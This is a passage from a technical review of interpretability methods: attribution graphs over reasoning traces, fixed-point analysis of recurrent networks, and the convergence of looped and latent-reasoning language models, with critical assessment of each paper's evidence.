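To evaluate a ranking, Wei and colleagues deleted the top-ranked units, up to 20% of those before the target, and measured how far the target's log-probability fell. A larger area under the resulting curve is better. These are the results for the word problems in GSM8K, where the last column gives the best result from asking a language model to rank the units:

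| Model that wrote the trace | AttriCoT | AttriCoT with pairs | Attention suppression | Prompted ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 231.0 | 232.4 | 195.6 | 135.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 216.7 | 218.6 | 181.8 | 153.5 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen3-8B | 138.6 | 139.7 | 123.4 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 166.6 | 168.0 | 161.3 | 72.1 |

Across five datasets and four models, AttriCoT beat suppression in 19 of 20 cases, though the two scored nearly the same on logic puzzles. The test favors AttriCoT because it scores rankings by deleting units, which is also how AttriCoT produces them. The results show that the effects of deleting units one at a time predict fairly well the effect of deleting several together, but not that AttriCoT comes closer than suppression to what the model would have written without those units.

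AttriCoT's coefficients also can't be multiplied along a path the way the shares in the example above can. Each equation takes the presence of a unit as input and outputs a log-probability, so one equation's output is not a valid input for the next. The scores can still show how reliance on the prompt changes over a trace. It was high at the beginning, fell, and typically rose again between the middle and about 80% of the way through. Wei and colleagues suggest that the model returns to the question to check its answer, but they have not yet tested this.

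### Attribution graphs over the whole trace

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, do sum over paths. The nodes of their graphs are pieces of text, whereas the graphs that explain a single step use features. Their method, CAGE, takes scores from any existing attribution method, sets negative scores to zero, scales each step's incoming scores to sum to one, and applies the matrix formula above. This gives each part of the prompt a share of the credit. The matrix arithmetic takes almost no time, but the underlying attribution method has to run on every generated sentence, not just the answer. The matrix formula is the one to implement, because the version printed for a single output stops at paths with one intermediate step and would give P1 only 0.24 and P2 0.31 in the example.

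Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five attribution methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their main measure, RISE, deletes prompt sentences from most to least credited and averages the probability the model gives to its original output. Lower scores are better, since deleting the most important sentences first should quickly make the output unlikely. On arithmetic problems with Llama 3 8B, summing over paths lowered the score from 0.285 to 0.221 with edges from sentence deletion, and from 0.429 to 0.412 with edges from a gradient method. CAGE beat direct attribution in all 120 comparisons on RISE and a related measure, with average gains of 11% to 16% depending on the dataset.

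Their other test is less convincing. They inserted irrelevant sentences into arithmetic problems and counted how many of the relevant sentences received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. CAGE won 17 of 20 comparisons and improved the score by 40% on average. But in the example they show, every second sentence is irrelevant, and a method that gave all sentences the same credit would get a perfect score. Summing over paths tends to spread credit more widely, so part of the improvement may come from the measure.

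Setting negative scores to zero also removes real effects, because a CAGE graph then has no edge for a step that makes another less likely. In the page-numbering problem that Bogdan and colleagues resampled, for example, adding up the 4s lowered the probability of a later recheck by 0.22. But Walker and Ewetz found that keeping negative values made the sums unstable, with signs flipping along the path and some totals growing very large.

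### Tracing back through spans of reasoning

A direct method reveals less about the prompt as the reasoning gets longer. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with one retrieval problem. As the reasoning grew, the share of credit for the answer assigned to reasoning tokens rose from about 80% to more than 90%. The share of relevant prompt tokens that ranked in the top tenth fell from 26% to below 10%.

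Their method, FlashTrace, uses the model's internal vectors. If z is one token's contribution to a vector y, its score is

max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − z‖₁),

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. The score measures how much y would shrink without z. Computing it separately for every pair of tokens would take hours on a long trace. FlashTrace instead adds up the vectors of a whole span, such as the answer, and scores each earlier token's contribution to the total. In attention, token j contributes the same transformed vector vⱼ to every later position i, multiplied by an attention weight aᵢⱼ. Its contribution to a span is therefore vⱼ · Σᵢ aᵢⱼ, and the program needs to compute vⱼ only once.

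FlashTrace first assigns credit for the answer to the prompt and reasoning tokens. It then repeats the process for the reasoning tokens, weighting each by the credit it received in the first pass. To get the prompt's final credit, it multiplies the prompt's second-pass credit by the fraction of first-pass credit that went to the reasoning, then adds the prompt's direct credit. For a 5,000-token span, this took under 20 seconds on five large GPUs, compared with over 38 minutes for the fastest competing method.

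FlashTrace's accuracy gains varied across tests. When the prompt contained a chain of ten variable assignments, it ranked 51% of the relevant tokens in its top tenth, compared with 17% for the best competitor. On RISE, where lower is better, it scored 0.128 on multi-step questions and 0.348 on competition mathematics, compared with 0.146 and 0.354 for the runner-up. Most of these tests used about 1,000 tokens of context, far fewer than an agent's context contains.

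Pan and colleagues' own comparison doesn't support their claim that the recursive step brings a significant improvement. On the multi-step questions, FlashTrace scored 0.127 on RISE with no recursion, 0.128 with one extra pass and 0.133 with three. A second measure improved only from 0.209 to 0.205 with one pass, and returned to 0.209 with three. On this dataset, at least, FlashTrace's advantage over other methods must come mainly from how it scores a span.

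One extra pass also covers only paths with a single intermediate step. In the worked example, it would give P1 0.24 and P2 0.31, which is the wrong order, and leave the remaining 0.45 on step A. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar objection for models that reason about images. In one picture, a police officer's cap was relevant to the answer. Out of 176 image patches, it ranked 164th by direct attribution, 51st along the strongest path and 2nd when the paper's method, VTRACE, summed over all paths. VTRACE also beat FlashTrace on RISE, but it differs in other ways, including how it balances images against text, so the scores do not isolate the benefit of counting more paths.

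*How Does Reasoning Flow?* builds a related graph from attention weights and uses the flow toward the answer to decide which tokens reinforcement learning should reward.

### Missing sentences and duplicate facts

Masking or deleting a sentence leaves the model with off-policy text. A calculation may follow a plan that is no longer there, or a "Wait" may remain without the statement it responded to. Some of the resulting drop in probability reflects how unlikely the text with the gap is under the model, rather than the model's use of the missing information. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge this problem with suppression. They tried to address it by correlating their suppression results with resampling results, but the correlations are too weak to rule it out.

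Duplicates cause the opposite error. In the base-16 trace, the model writes 419,430 at the end of its addition, repeats it in the next sentence, and writes it again two sentences later. Deleting any one copy may have almost no effect on a later step that uses the number, because the model can read another. Each copy then gets a score near zero, even if deleting all three would make that step very unlikely. A linear equation cannot represent this joint dependence. Adding terms for pairs would help with double copies but not triple ones, and a trace of 144 sentences has 10,296 pairs. CAGE can make the error worse because it scales the scores to sum to one, which magnifies noise when every true effect on a step is close to zero.

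### Tool outputs

In an agent loop, some nodes contain text that the model did not write. *Tokengeist* (2026) builds graphs of agent conversations by tracing each assistant turn back through its context. Direct attribution gave any credit to fewer than 20% of the true source turns two steps back from the target, while recursive tracing reached more than half at every distance. Recursion raised the F1 score for links between turns by 23 to 44 percentage points when attention weights were used as the scorer.

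A scorer that matched turns only by meaning, without looking inside the model, also improved. The share of true sources it found rose from 58.5% to 80.7% on one set of conversations and from 39.8% to 76.5% on another. This is useful for finding where a piece of information entered a conversation. But since the scorer did well without examining the model, the result also suggests that these scores are weak evidence of how the model used the information.

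Tool outputs also break the chain of influence. Suppose that step A in the worked example was a search result, and that the model had used P1 to write the query. If the graph treats A as an outside source, A gets 0.75 of the credit, P2 gets 0.25, and P1 again gets none. Running the attribution method on A's own text would only show which earlier words made the result predictable to the model, because the search engine produced the result. A log can supply the missing link from the query to the result, but measuring that link's weight requires running the search again with a different query.

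A graph of the text can also miss influence that passes through the environment. For example, a test might fail because of a file the agent edited much earlier. To check for this, a researcher would have to undo the edit and run the test again.

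## How dynamical-systems analysis explained recurrent networks

Resampling and attribution graphs explain one trace at a time, whereas dynamical-systems analysis uses the update rule that generates every step to describe where a system will go from any possible state. Researchers developed the approach discussed here for *recurrent neural networks*, which were widely used for text before transformers replaced them.

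A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and keeps a state h, a vector of fixed size. At every step it applies the same function F to the state and the current input x:

h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t)).

When the input is text, x(t) is the vector for one word. The network has no direct access to earlier words, so the state h must carry any information about them that later steps use. A linear *readout* turns the final state into an answer. The simplest design, the vanilla network, computes the new state with matrix multiplications followed by a simple nonlinear function. Other designs, including the LSTM, the GRU and the update-gate network, add learned gates that control how much of the old state each step keeps.

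### Fixed points and slow points

Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, explain such a network by finding the states at which it barely moves. The input stays constant at some value x\*, usually zero, and the speed of the network at state h is

q(h) = ½ ‖F(h, x\*) − h‖².

This form is for networks that move in discrete steps; Sussillo and Barak worked mainly in continuous time. The speed q is zero exactly at a fixed point, a state that F maps to itself. A program minimizes q many times, starting from states that the network visited while doing its task. This finds both fixed points that attract the network and fixed points that repel it in some directions, whereas running the network until it settled would find only the attracting ones.

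Near a fixed point h\*, a linear rule approximates F. If Δh is the displacement from h\*, and x\* is zero, then

Δh(t+1) ≈ J·Δh(t) + K·x(t).

The Jacobian J describes how a small change in the state affects the next state, and K does the same for a change in the input. Along an eigenvector of J, each step multiplies the displacement by the eigenvalue λ, so after k steps the factor is λᵏ. The displacement shrinks if the size of λ is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and make the state rotate. The eigenvalues distinguish several structures:

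- At a *stable* fixed point, every eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in size, so nearby states return to it. It is the simplest kind of attractor.
- A *saddle* attracts the state in some directions and repels it in others. Saddles often lie on the border between the regions that lead to two different attractors.
- A *line attractor* is a continuous row of fixed points. Each has one eigenvalue close to 1, along the line, and smaller ones in all other directions. A disturbed state returns to the line but not to its old place on it, so its position can store a number.

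The linear rule can also work at *slow points*, where q is small but not zero, if the remaining drift is negligible over the length of the task.

### A two-dimensional example

Consider a state with two coordinates, a and b, whose eigenvalues are 1.0 and 0.5. A positive word has x = 1, a negative word has x = −1 and a neutral word has x = 0:

a(t+1) = 1.0·a(t) + x(t),  b(t+1) = 0.5·b(t) + x(t).

| Word | x | a | b |
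|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 0 |
| great | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| good | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| the | 0 | 2 | 0.75 |
| table | 0 | 2 | 0.375 |
| awful | −1 | 1 | −0.8125 |
| ten more neutral words | 0 | 1 | −0.0008 |

Evidence adds up along the coordinate a, which always equals the number of positive words minus the number of negative ones. The coordinate b mostly reflects the last few words, because evidence fades along it. Without input, every state with b = 0 is a fixed point, and together these states form a line attractor.

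The *time constant* of an eigenvalue is the number of steps in which a displacement shrinks to about 37% of its size:

τ = −1 / ln|λ|.

An eigenvalue of 0.5 gives 1.4 steps, 0.99 gives 99.5 and 0.999 gives about 1,000. At exactly 1 the displacement never fades.

Trained networks usually store information along a different direction from the one that determines which inputs they retain. Suppose that half of b also flows into a at every step, so that a(t+1) = a(t) + 0.5·b(t) + x(t). A push of 1 on b alone takes the state from (0, 1) to (0.5, 0.5), then to (0.75, 0.25), and toward (1, 0). A push of (1, −1) fades away. Only the sum a + b lasts. The weights in that sum, (1, 1), form the *left eigenvector*, which determines how much of an input the network retains. The *right eigenvector*, (1, 0), is the direction in which the network stores it.

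### Three networks that nobody designed

Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to store three bits. A brief pulse of +1 or −1 on one of three input lines set the matching bit, which the network had to hold until the next pulse on that line. The minimization found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of three bits, and saddles with a single unstable direction lay between them. To test whether the network used a saddle to switch memories, they varied the strength of a pulse that flips one bit. Stronger pulses brought the state closer to the saddle, until it crossed over to the other memory. Two more fixed points, with four unstable directions each, had no obvious use, so finding a fixed point doesn't prove that the network uses it.

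Another network, with 200 units, produced sine waves at 51 frequencies, each set by a constant input. For each frequency, the network's state moved in a circle with a fixed point in the middle. The eigenvalues at that point implied a rotation speed that closely matched the wave's frequency, even though the state stayed far from any fixed point, where the method might have failed.

The last network had to output the average of the two most recent pulses, which requires storing two numbers. It had 100 units, and its slow points formed a two-dimensional sheet with only two true fixed points. Sussillo and Barak ran the network for 1,000 seconds to map the drift along the sheet. An ordinary trial took only about 30 seconds, so an imperfect memory was good enough for the task. They deliberately kept all three tasks simple and left open whether the method would work on harder ones.

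### Counting sentiment along a line

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues applied the method to real text. They trained four kinds of network to tell positive from negative text on three datasets: 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 IMDB movie reviews and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

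Their main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. Two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance in its state, while an untrained LSTM's activity was spread over many more. They found roughly 500 approximate fixed points, which lay along a curve. At these points, the slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens, and the next two had time constants of about 100. The average review is about 175 words long. By the formula above, 84% of the first word's effect remains along the slowest direction at the end of such a review, compared with 17% along a direction with a time constant of 100.

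Along the slowest direction, positive and negative words had effects of opposite sign, and neutral words had almost none. The right eigenvector pointed along the line of fixed points, which was aligned with the readout. The LSTM therefore adds up the sentiment of the words, roughly as coordinate a does in the example.

The linear approximation worked well for one step but poorly over many. Given the true state, the linearization around the nearest fixed point predicted the next state with an error of around 10%. When the researchers ran it over many steps, the errors accumulated and the trajectories diverged. The linearized LSTM also classified reviews much less accurately than the original. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so the linearized LSTM did poorly because of approximation errors, not because the task required a complicated computation.

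The test accuracies show how much of the networks' success could come from counting words. A *bag-of-words* model adds up one learned weight per word and ignores word order.

| Model | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.4% | 88.5% | 79.7% |
| Vanilla | 93.0% | 87.1% | 78.1% |
| Update-gate | 95.7% | 88.0% | 77.7% |
| GRU | 95.8% | 86.9% | 80.3% |
| LSTM | 95.1% | 86.9% | 80.1% |

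On IMDB, a bag-of-words model beat every recurrent network. The line attractor thus explains most of the networks' accuracy, but a much simpler model also achieves most of that accuracy. The line attractor does not explain the two extra points that the gated networks gained on Yelp. It appeared in nearly every combination of network and dataset, but the vanilla network trained on Yelp had an unstable oscillation instead.

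Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, extended the account to more than two classes. The states of a network that sorts news into three topics filled a flat triangle. Two dimensions are enough for three topics because the answer depends only on the topics' running totals relative to one another. In general, N classes need N − 1 dimensions. Networks that predicted star ratings also used a plane. They could predict these shapes from how often each word occurred in each class of the training data, without looking inside the network. The match isn't always exact, because strong regularization, a training penalty on large weights, can reduce the number of dimensions.

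### How "not" changes the words after it

A running total of word sentiment cannot handle "not bad", because the effect of "bad" has to depend on the word before it. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) looked for the mechanism that handles this dependence in a GRU trained on Yelp reviews. Shuffling the words of each review lowered the GRU's accuracy by about 4%, to nearly that of a bag-of-words model.

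The first networks were trained on a toy language in which "extremely" doubled the value of the next word and "not" reversed the values of the next four. Ordinary words moved the state along the line attractor, while modifiers pushed it off. The matrix K, which determines the effect of an input, depends on the state. On the line, "bad" lowered the readout by 1. After "not", the state was in a region where K was different, so "bad" raised the readout by 1. The modifier's effect ended when the state returned to the line.

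To find modifiers in real reviews, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed K. The words with large effects included "not", "never" and "very", as well as less obvious ones such as "two" and "poisoning". Two directions, perpendicular to the line attractor, captured 96.2% of the variance in where modifiers pushed the state. Displacements along them faded with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 tokens. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo describe the effects as lasting tens of tokens, which seems too long, since even with a time constant of 4.3, only about 10% of the displacement is left after ten tokens.

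To test causation, they removed the modifier directions from the state at every step. The GRU still added up sentiment, but it no longer responded to modifiers, and its accuracy fell about as much as when they shuffled the words. Removing random directions had almost no effect. The network's learned starting state also had a component in the modifier directions, which gave extra weight to the opening words of a review. Removing that component reduced the number of correct answers on the test set by 68.

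Maheswaranathan and Sussillo then built their explanation into a bag-of-words model by adding modifiers whose effects fade over time and extra weight for the beginning and end of a review. Accuracy on Yelp rose from 93.57% to 95.63%, closing about 90% of the gap to the GRU's 95.84%. Because they fitted the new weights to the reviews, this result shows that the mechanism is sufficient for most of the gain. The evidence that the GRU uses this mechanism comes from removing the directions.

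The study also shows a risk in looking only at the top principal components, the directions of greatest variance. The modifiers' effects did not appear in the top two, and Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found them only by looking for changes in K.

### Switching between linear approximations

The standard method doesn't specify which fixed point to use for a state that lies between several, or far from all of them. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, train a second system alongside the recurrent network to solve this problem. It has its own state, a(t), and a small *expansion network*, E, that chooses a point e around which to linearize:

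e = E(a(t)),
a(t+1) = e + J(e)·[a(t) − e] + K(e)·[x(t) − x\*].

J and K come from the recurrent network. Training pushes both systems to solve the task and keeps e close to a fixed or slow point and a(t) close to the recurrent network's state. Because E gives a point for every state, the model also covers regions away from the fixed points.

Smith and colleagues tested this on the three-bit memory and on a task in which the network adds up one of two noisy signals and ignores the other. Their model had less error simulating whole trials than the standard method had predicting one step at a time from the true state.

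However, training the two systems together can change the network being explained. In the memory task, an ordinary GRU had stable points with saddles between them. The jointly trained GRU used eight points with eigenvalues close to 1, and it moved to this solution even when Smith and colleagues started it from the ordinary GRU's weights. Joint training had therefore made the network easier for their model to describe. On the other task, joint training hardly changed the solution.

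The theory behind linearization also does not cover perfect line attractors. The Hartman–Grobman theorem guarantees that a linear approximation has the same qualitative behavior as the original system near a fixed point, but only if no eigenvalue has magnitude exactly 1, and a perfect line attractor has such an eigenvalue. Smith and colleagues say this has not caused major problems in practice, so the case for linearizing around line attractors is empirical.

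### Do separately trained networks work the same way?

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks: storing three bits, producing sine waves and adding up one of two signals. The networks differed in architecture, nonlinear function, size, regularization and random starting weights.

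The researchers first compared the geometry of the networks' states by checking how well a linear transformation could align them. The networks clustered by architecture and nonlinear function, and some trained networks resembled untrained ones more than they resembled trained networks with a different nonlinear function. The researchers then compared the networks' dynamics. For the memory task, they drew a graph of each network's fixed points, with edges weighted by how often a small push from one point led to another. These graphs were very similar across architectures. The linear approximations also showed a common strategy for adding up signals, though gated networks spread it over more directions.

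The agreement has limits. The graph comparison requires networks to have the same number of fixed points, so the researchers discarded the networks with an unusual number, which made up less than 10% of the total. The remaining networks therefore look somewhat more alike than the full set. In the signal task, the arrangement of fixed points still varied with the nonlinear function.

Other tasks produced less agreement. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2024), in *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space*, trained small networks to sort requests to a voice assistant into seven types. Aitken and colleagues' rule predicts a six-dimensional continuous attractor, but the networks that Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues analyzed had three to five separate attractors with saddles between them, and the number depended on the network's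 type and size. Three attractors alone cannot distinguish seven types of request, so the network's answer must also depend on where its state is when the sentence ends. They left the role of the fixed points to future work.

Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, showed that networks can solve even the classic tasks with different dynamics. They trained a reference network on each task, then trained new networks on the same task with a penalty if their activity could linearly predict the reference network's. The new networks solved the tasks without using fixed-point attractors or slow points to store information. When adding up signals, for example, they kept the total in oscillating activity. They still had unstable fixed points, but did not appear to use them for memory. Ordinary training led to the usual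 line attractors for every random seed and initialization scale they tried. The similar dynamics found across networks therefore reflect ordinary training's bias toward simple solutions.

Some dynamics are present before training. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) examines the Continuous Thought Machine, an image classifier that updates its state over a series of ticks. Its fixed point moved at every tick, and the state followed about one tick behind. Each fixed point attracted nearby states, but the same was true in an untrained version, where the largest eigenvalue had a median size of 0.05. The attraction came from the architecture. Without an untrained network for comparison, an attractor in a trained network is therefore weak evidence of a learned mechanism.

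### What made the method work

Five conditions made these explanations possible:

- **A complete state of fixed size.** Given the same later inputs, two runs with the same h have the same future, whatever text came before. If h left out something that mattered, two runs could pass through the same point and then separate, and a map of fixed points could not explain why.
- **One smooth update rule.** The network applies the same F at every step, so a fixed point found once applies throughout a run. F also has useful derivatives, which the search for fixed points and the Jacobian both require. Looped language models keep such a rule between tokens, but sampling a token interrupts it.
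- **Low-dimensional activity.** The program can find fixed points among hundreds of dimensions, but people can interpret the result only if a few directions carry the computation. These need not be the directions with the most activity, as the modifier words show.
- **A meaningful zero input.** A fixed point exists only relative to a constant input, while real text changes at every step. For the sentiment networks, zero was a reasonable stand-in for a neutral word, and linearizing around the average word instead gave the same results. The sine-wave network needed its actual input, because its fixed points did not exist without it.
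- **Causal tests.** Fixed points can exist without being used. Varying the strength of a pulse showed that the memory network switched by way of a saddle, and removing the modifier directions showed that the GRU needed them to process words such as "not".

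## Applying dynamical analysis to models that loop on hidden states

Looped models and *latent reasoning models* such as COCONUT pass vectors from one step to the next without sampling a token in between. A looped model repeats its layers before emitting each token, while a latent reasoning model feeds back its final vector a set number of times before writing an answer. Because these steps involve no sampling, researchers can look for fixed points and compute Jacobians much as they did for recurrent networks.

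Looped models fit the method better. While a looped model works on one token, the text does not change, so its update is

h(r+1) = F(h(r), e),

where h(r) holds the vectors at all positions after r loops and e is the embedded text. The function F is smooth and the same in every loop, and the input really is constant. In a latent reasoning model, by contrast, every pass adds a position, and later passes attend to all the earlier ones. The latest vector is therefore only part of the state.

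### Cycles in looped models

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo et al., 2026) looked for fixed points in four models. One of them, the retrofitted Llama, is an ordinary Llama model that other researchers converted to looping.

| Model | Layers before, in and after the loop | Typical loops in training | Adds the input again in every loop | Normalizes the residual stream | Settles |
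|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 2, 4, 2 | 32 | Yes | In every layer | Yes |
| Retrofitted Llama | 4, 6, 4 | 32 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Parcae 770M | 6, 6, 6 | 8 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ouro 1.4B | 0, 24, 0 | 4 | No | After every loop | No |

They ran each model for 128 loops on 256 GSM8K problems and measured how far each layer's output was from its value in the last loop. The distance fell quickly in three models, while Ouro kept drifting. Ouro's steps from one loop to the next also became small, so small steps alone do not prove convergence. For example, steps of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink toward zero, but their sum grows without limit. *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026) reports that the states and attention patterns of Huginn and four Parcae models changed less and less from loop to loop, which alone does not prove convergence either.

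Once the state has converged, it is the same at the same point in every loop, but it can still change between layers. Suppose the loop has three layers, B₁, B₂ and B₃, and X is a fixed point, so that B₃(B₂(B₁(X))) = X. Applying B₁ to both sides shows that Y = B₁(X) is a fixed point of the same loop started at the second layer. The loop therefore has a fixed point for each starting layer, and the converged model passes through these states in the same order every loop.

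Once the state settles, so does attention. Blayney and colleagues prove that, from one loop to the next,

change in attention pattern ≤ (Mκ/√d) · change in state,

where M is an upper limit on the size of the attention layer's input, κ is the size of the product of its query and key matrices, and d is the number of entries in a query.

A few tokens circle or slide instead of settling. In Huginn, such tokens made up about 0.02% of tokens in GSM8K problems, and 0.14% after a long system prompt describing a persona. The classification depends on thresholds that Blayney and colleagues chose by eye, but these tokens were rare under every setting they tried.

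Tokens also converge after different numbers of loops. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) counted a token in Huginn as converged once its vector changed by less than 2% per loop. Later tokens sometimes converged before earlier ones, and a token's position in the text hardly predicted how many loops it needed.

Huang and colleagues also describe a causal test. A looped model normally caches separate keys and values for each loop. If the states have settled, later tokens should be able to attend to the final loop's entries in every loop. This substitution barely changed Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K, but Ouro's collapsed.

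### The spectral radius and the repeated input

To explain why some models settle, Blayney and colleagues write the update as

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·e + R(x(t), e).

A determines how much of the old state carries over, B brings in the text again, and R stands for everything nonlinear. The analysis then drops R, which leaves a linear system. If the state is a single number, A = 0.48 and B = 1, the update is x(t+1) = 0.48·x(t) + e. Its fixed point is e/0.52, or about 1.92e. Every loop multiplies the remaining distance to that point by 0.48, so about 2.5% is left after five loops. When the state is a vector, the corresponding quantity is the *spectral radius* of A, the size of its largest eigenvalue, and the linear system converges only if this is below 1. If the model does not add the input again, the residual stream carries the old state over unchanged, so A is the identity matrix and its spectral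 radius is 1.

The measured values for three retrofitted models were 0.48 (Llama), 0.45 (TinyLlama) and 0.52 (OLMo-2). Huginn's was 0.24, but Blayney and colleagues warn that the equation does not hold for models that normalize the residual stream, such as Huginn and Ouro.

Even for the retrofitted models, a spectral radius below 1 for A is neither necessary nor sufficient for the full model to converge, because R contains the attention and feed-forward layers. Stability at a fixed point depends on the full Jacobian, which is A plus the derivative of R. If A is 0.5 and R has a slope of 1, a disturbance grows by half in every loop. If A is 1.2 and R has a slope of −0.5, it shrinks. Blayney and colleagues computed eigenvalues for the Jacobian of a whole loop, but only in untrained networks.

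Those untrained networks, with 12 layers and five random starts per design, show that the architecture strongly affects whether the state settles. Most designs settled when they added the input in every loop, and none did without it. Ouro's arrangement of normalization was unstable with or without the repeated input. One design without the repeated input looked stable by cosine similarity, but its state was growing without limit, so each loop's contribution hardly changed the state's direction. As with the Continuous Thought Machine, settling alone is not evidence of learning.

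Adding the input in every loop, as Huginn does, is not enough to produce a usable fixed point, because training also matters. Huang and colleagues trained models of Huginn's design with exactly five loops. When they propagated errors back through all five, running the model for 64 loops raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by over 25%. Sharing the final cache entries raised it by 21%. When they propagated errors back through only the last two loops, the increases were at most 2% and 3%.

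### Running more loops than in training

A model that has settled can keep looping without harm. Blayney and colleagues cite earlier work in which Huginn performed as well or better when it ran for more loops than in training, while Ouro performed worse. The two models differ in many ways, so Blayney and colleagues also trained small Parcae models in which a single number, ρ, replaced the matrix A. Training used eight loops on average and never more than 16.

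With ρ = 0.25, perplexity stayed steady far beyond 16 loops, and each layer's attention kept the same character through loop 128. With ρ = 1, the residual stream kept growing, perplexity rose, and the layers' attention drifted. This is the best evidence that stability itself makes extra loops safe, but it does not show that they are useful. At a fixed point, another loop returns the same state and cannot improve the answer. Blayney and colleagues leave open whether settling into a fixed point helps or restricts reasoning.

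### What the fixed points leave unexplained

A fixed point explains why a layer's attention pattern repeats from loop to loop, but not what the layer computes. Blayney and colleagues measured how evenly each layer spreads its attention over earlier tokens, then correlated the profile across layers with that of a comparable model without loops. The correlation was 0.89 for the retrofitted Llama, 0.81 for Parcae, 0.47 for Ouro and −0.24 for Huginn. The retrofitted Llama's high correlation is unsurprising because it inherited its layers from Llama. But Huginn converges without resembling an ordinary model, and Ouro moderately resembles one even though it drifts, so we can't tell how a model divides work among its layers from whether it converges.

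The recurrent sentiment networks were easier to explain because their many fixed points formed a line, and the state's position along it stored the running total. For looped models, Blayney and colleagues report where the state settles for each text, which is closer to the result of a computation than to its method. Any step-by-step algorithm would have to run before the state settles. In Huginn, a probe's accuracy on science questions rose for about ten loops and then leveled off, which suggests gradual work. Finding such an algorithm would require intervening during those early loops.

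### COCONUT and CODI as dynamical systems

COCONUT starts from a model that writes out its reasoning and, in stages, replaces the written steps with latent vectors. CODI trains one model to reason both ways and pushes its hidden state just before the answer to be the same in both. Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, compared versions of both built on GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters. For 8,792 GSM8K problems, they recorded the six latent vectors z₁ to z₆ and measured the size of each step, the angle between successive steps, and

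λ(t) = ln( ‖z(t+1) − z(t)‖ / ‖z(t) − z(t−1)‖ ).

The paper treats a positive λ as local divergence and a negative λ as convergence. CODI's values were negative throughout, while COCONUT's had a sharp positive spike at the third step. The paper concludes that CODI behaves as a stable attractor and COCONUT as an unstable, expanding system. Adding SIM-CoT, a training method that ties each latent vector to a written reasoning step, removed COCONUT's spike and made CODI's values more negative.

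The measurements don't support such strong labels. A Lyapunov exponent measures stability by whether two nearby trajectories separate. Duraipandian and colleagues call λ a surrogate for it, but λ only compares the lengths of successive steps on one trajectory. If a state moves from 0 to 1 to 3, λ is ln 2, or 0.69, regardless of what a neighboring state would do. Six vectors give only four values of λ, which is too few to establish where the system would go if it continued. CODI's successive steps mostly pointed in opposite directions and its vectors formed two clusters, so the system could be alternating between two regions instead of converging to one.

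In a more direct test, the researchers added noise to the input and ran the models again. In the SIM-CoT versions, COCONUT's vectors moved further relative to their size than CODI's, but the researchers attribute this to COCONUT's vectors being smaller to begin with. The paper is also inconsistent about how path length relates to correctness. The discussion links right answers to longer paths in COCONUT and shorter ones in CODI, but the appendix reports slightly longer paths for right answers in both.

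In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a simple update rule describes the latent steps. They trained linear maps and small neural networks to predict each latent vector from up to five preceding ones. On arithmetic, the neural networks predicted COCONUT's and CODI's vectors best, with linear maps close behind. On a task that requires following links through a graph, nothing did meaningfully better than copying the previous vector, because the vectors barely changed. The reported scores are averages over different numbers of preceding vectors, so they do not show whether the latest vector alone is enough to predict the next.

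### How often the latent steps are unnecessary

A trajectory explains an answer only if the answer depends on it. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) ended the latent reasoning early and checked whether the answer matched the one the model gave after all six steps. In the workshop version, which covers GPT-2 small, COCONUT needed on average 69% of its steps on arithmetic before its answer stopped changing, and CODI needed 54%. On two logic tasks, they needed between 0% and 4%, while models that wrote out their reasoning needed 47% to 98% on the same tasks.

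Dilgren and Wiegreffe's results undermine a popular account of COCONUT, suggested by its developers, that the model holds several possible paths in its vectors at once and searches them in parallel. On ProsQA, the harder logic task, COCONUT answered 98% of questions correctly, compared with 74% for a model with written reasoning and 76% for one that answered directly. But COCONUT had also trained on worked solutions, which the direct-answer model never saw. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore trained models that could each answer directly, after written reasoning or after latent steps. On the logic tasks, the direct and latent modes differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

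In the same comparison on arithmetic, latent steps raised accuracy by 5.9 points in one of the four models and by 0.9 in another, and slightly lowered it in the other two. Written reasoning was more accurate than latent reasoning in all four, by 3.5 to 29.3 points.

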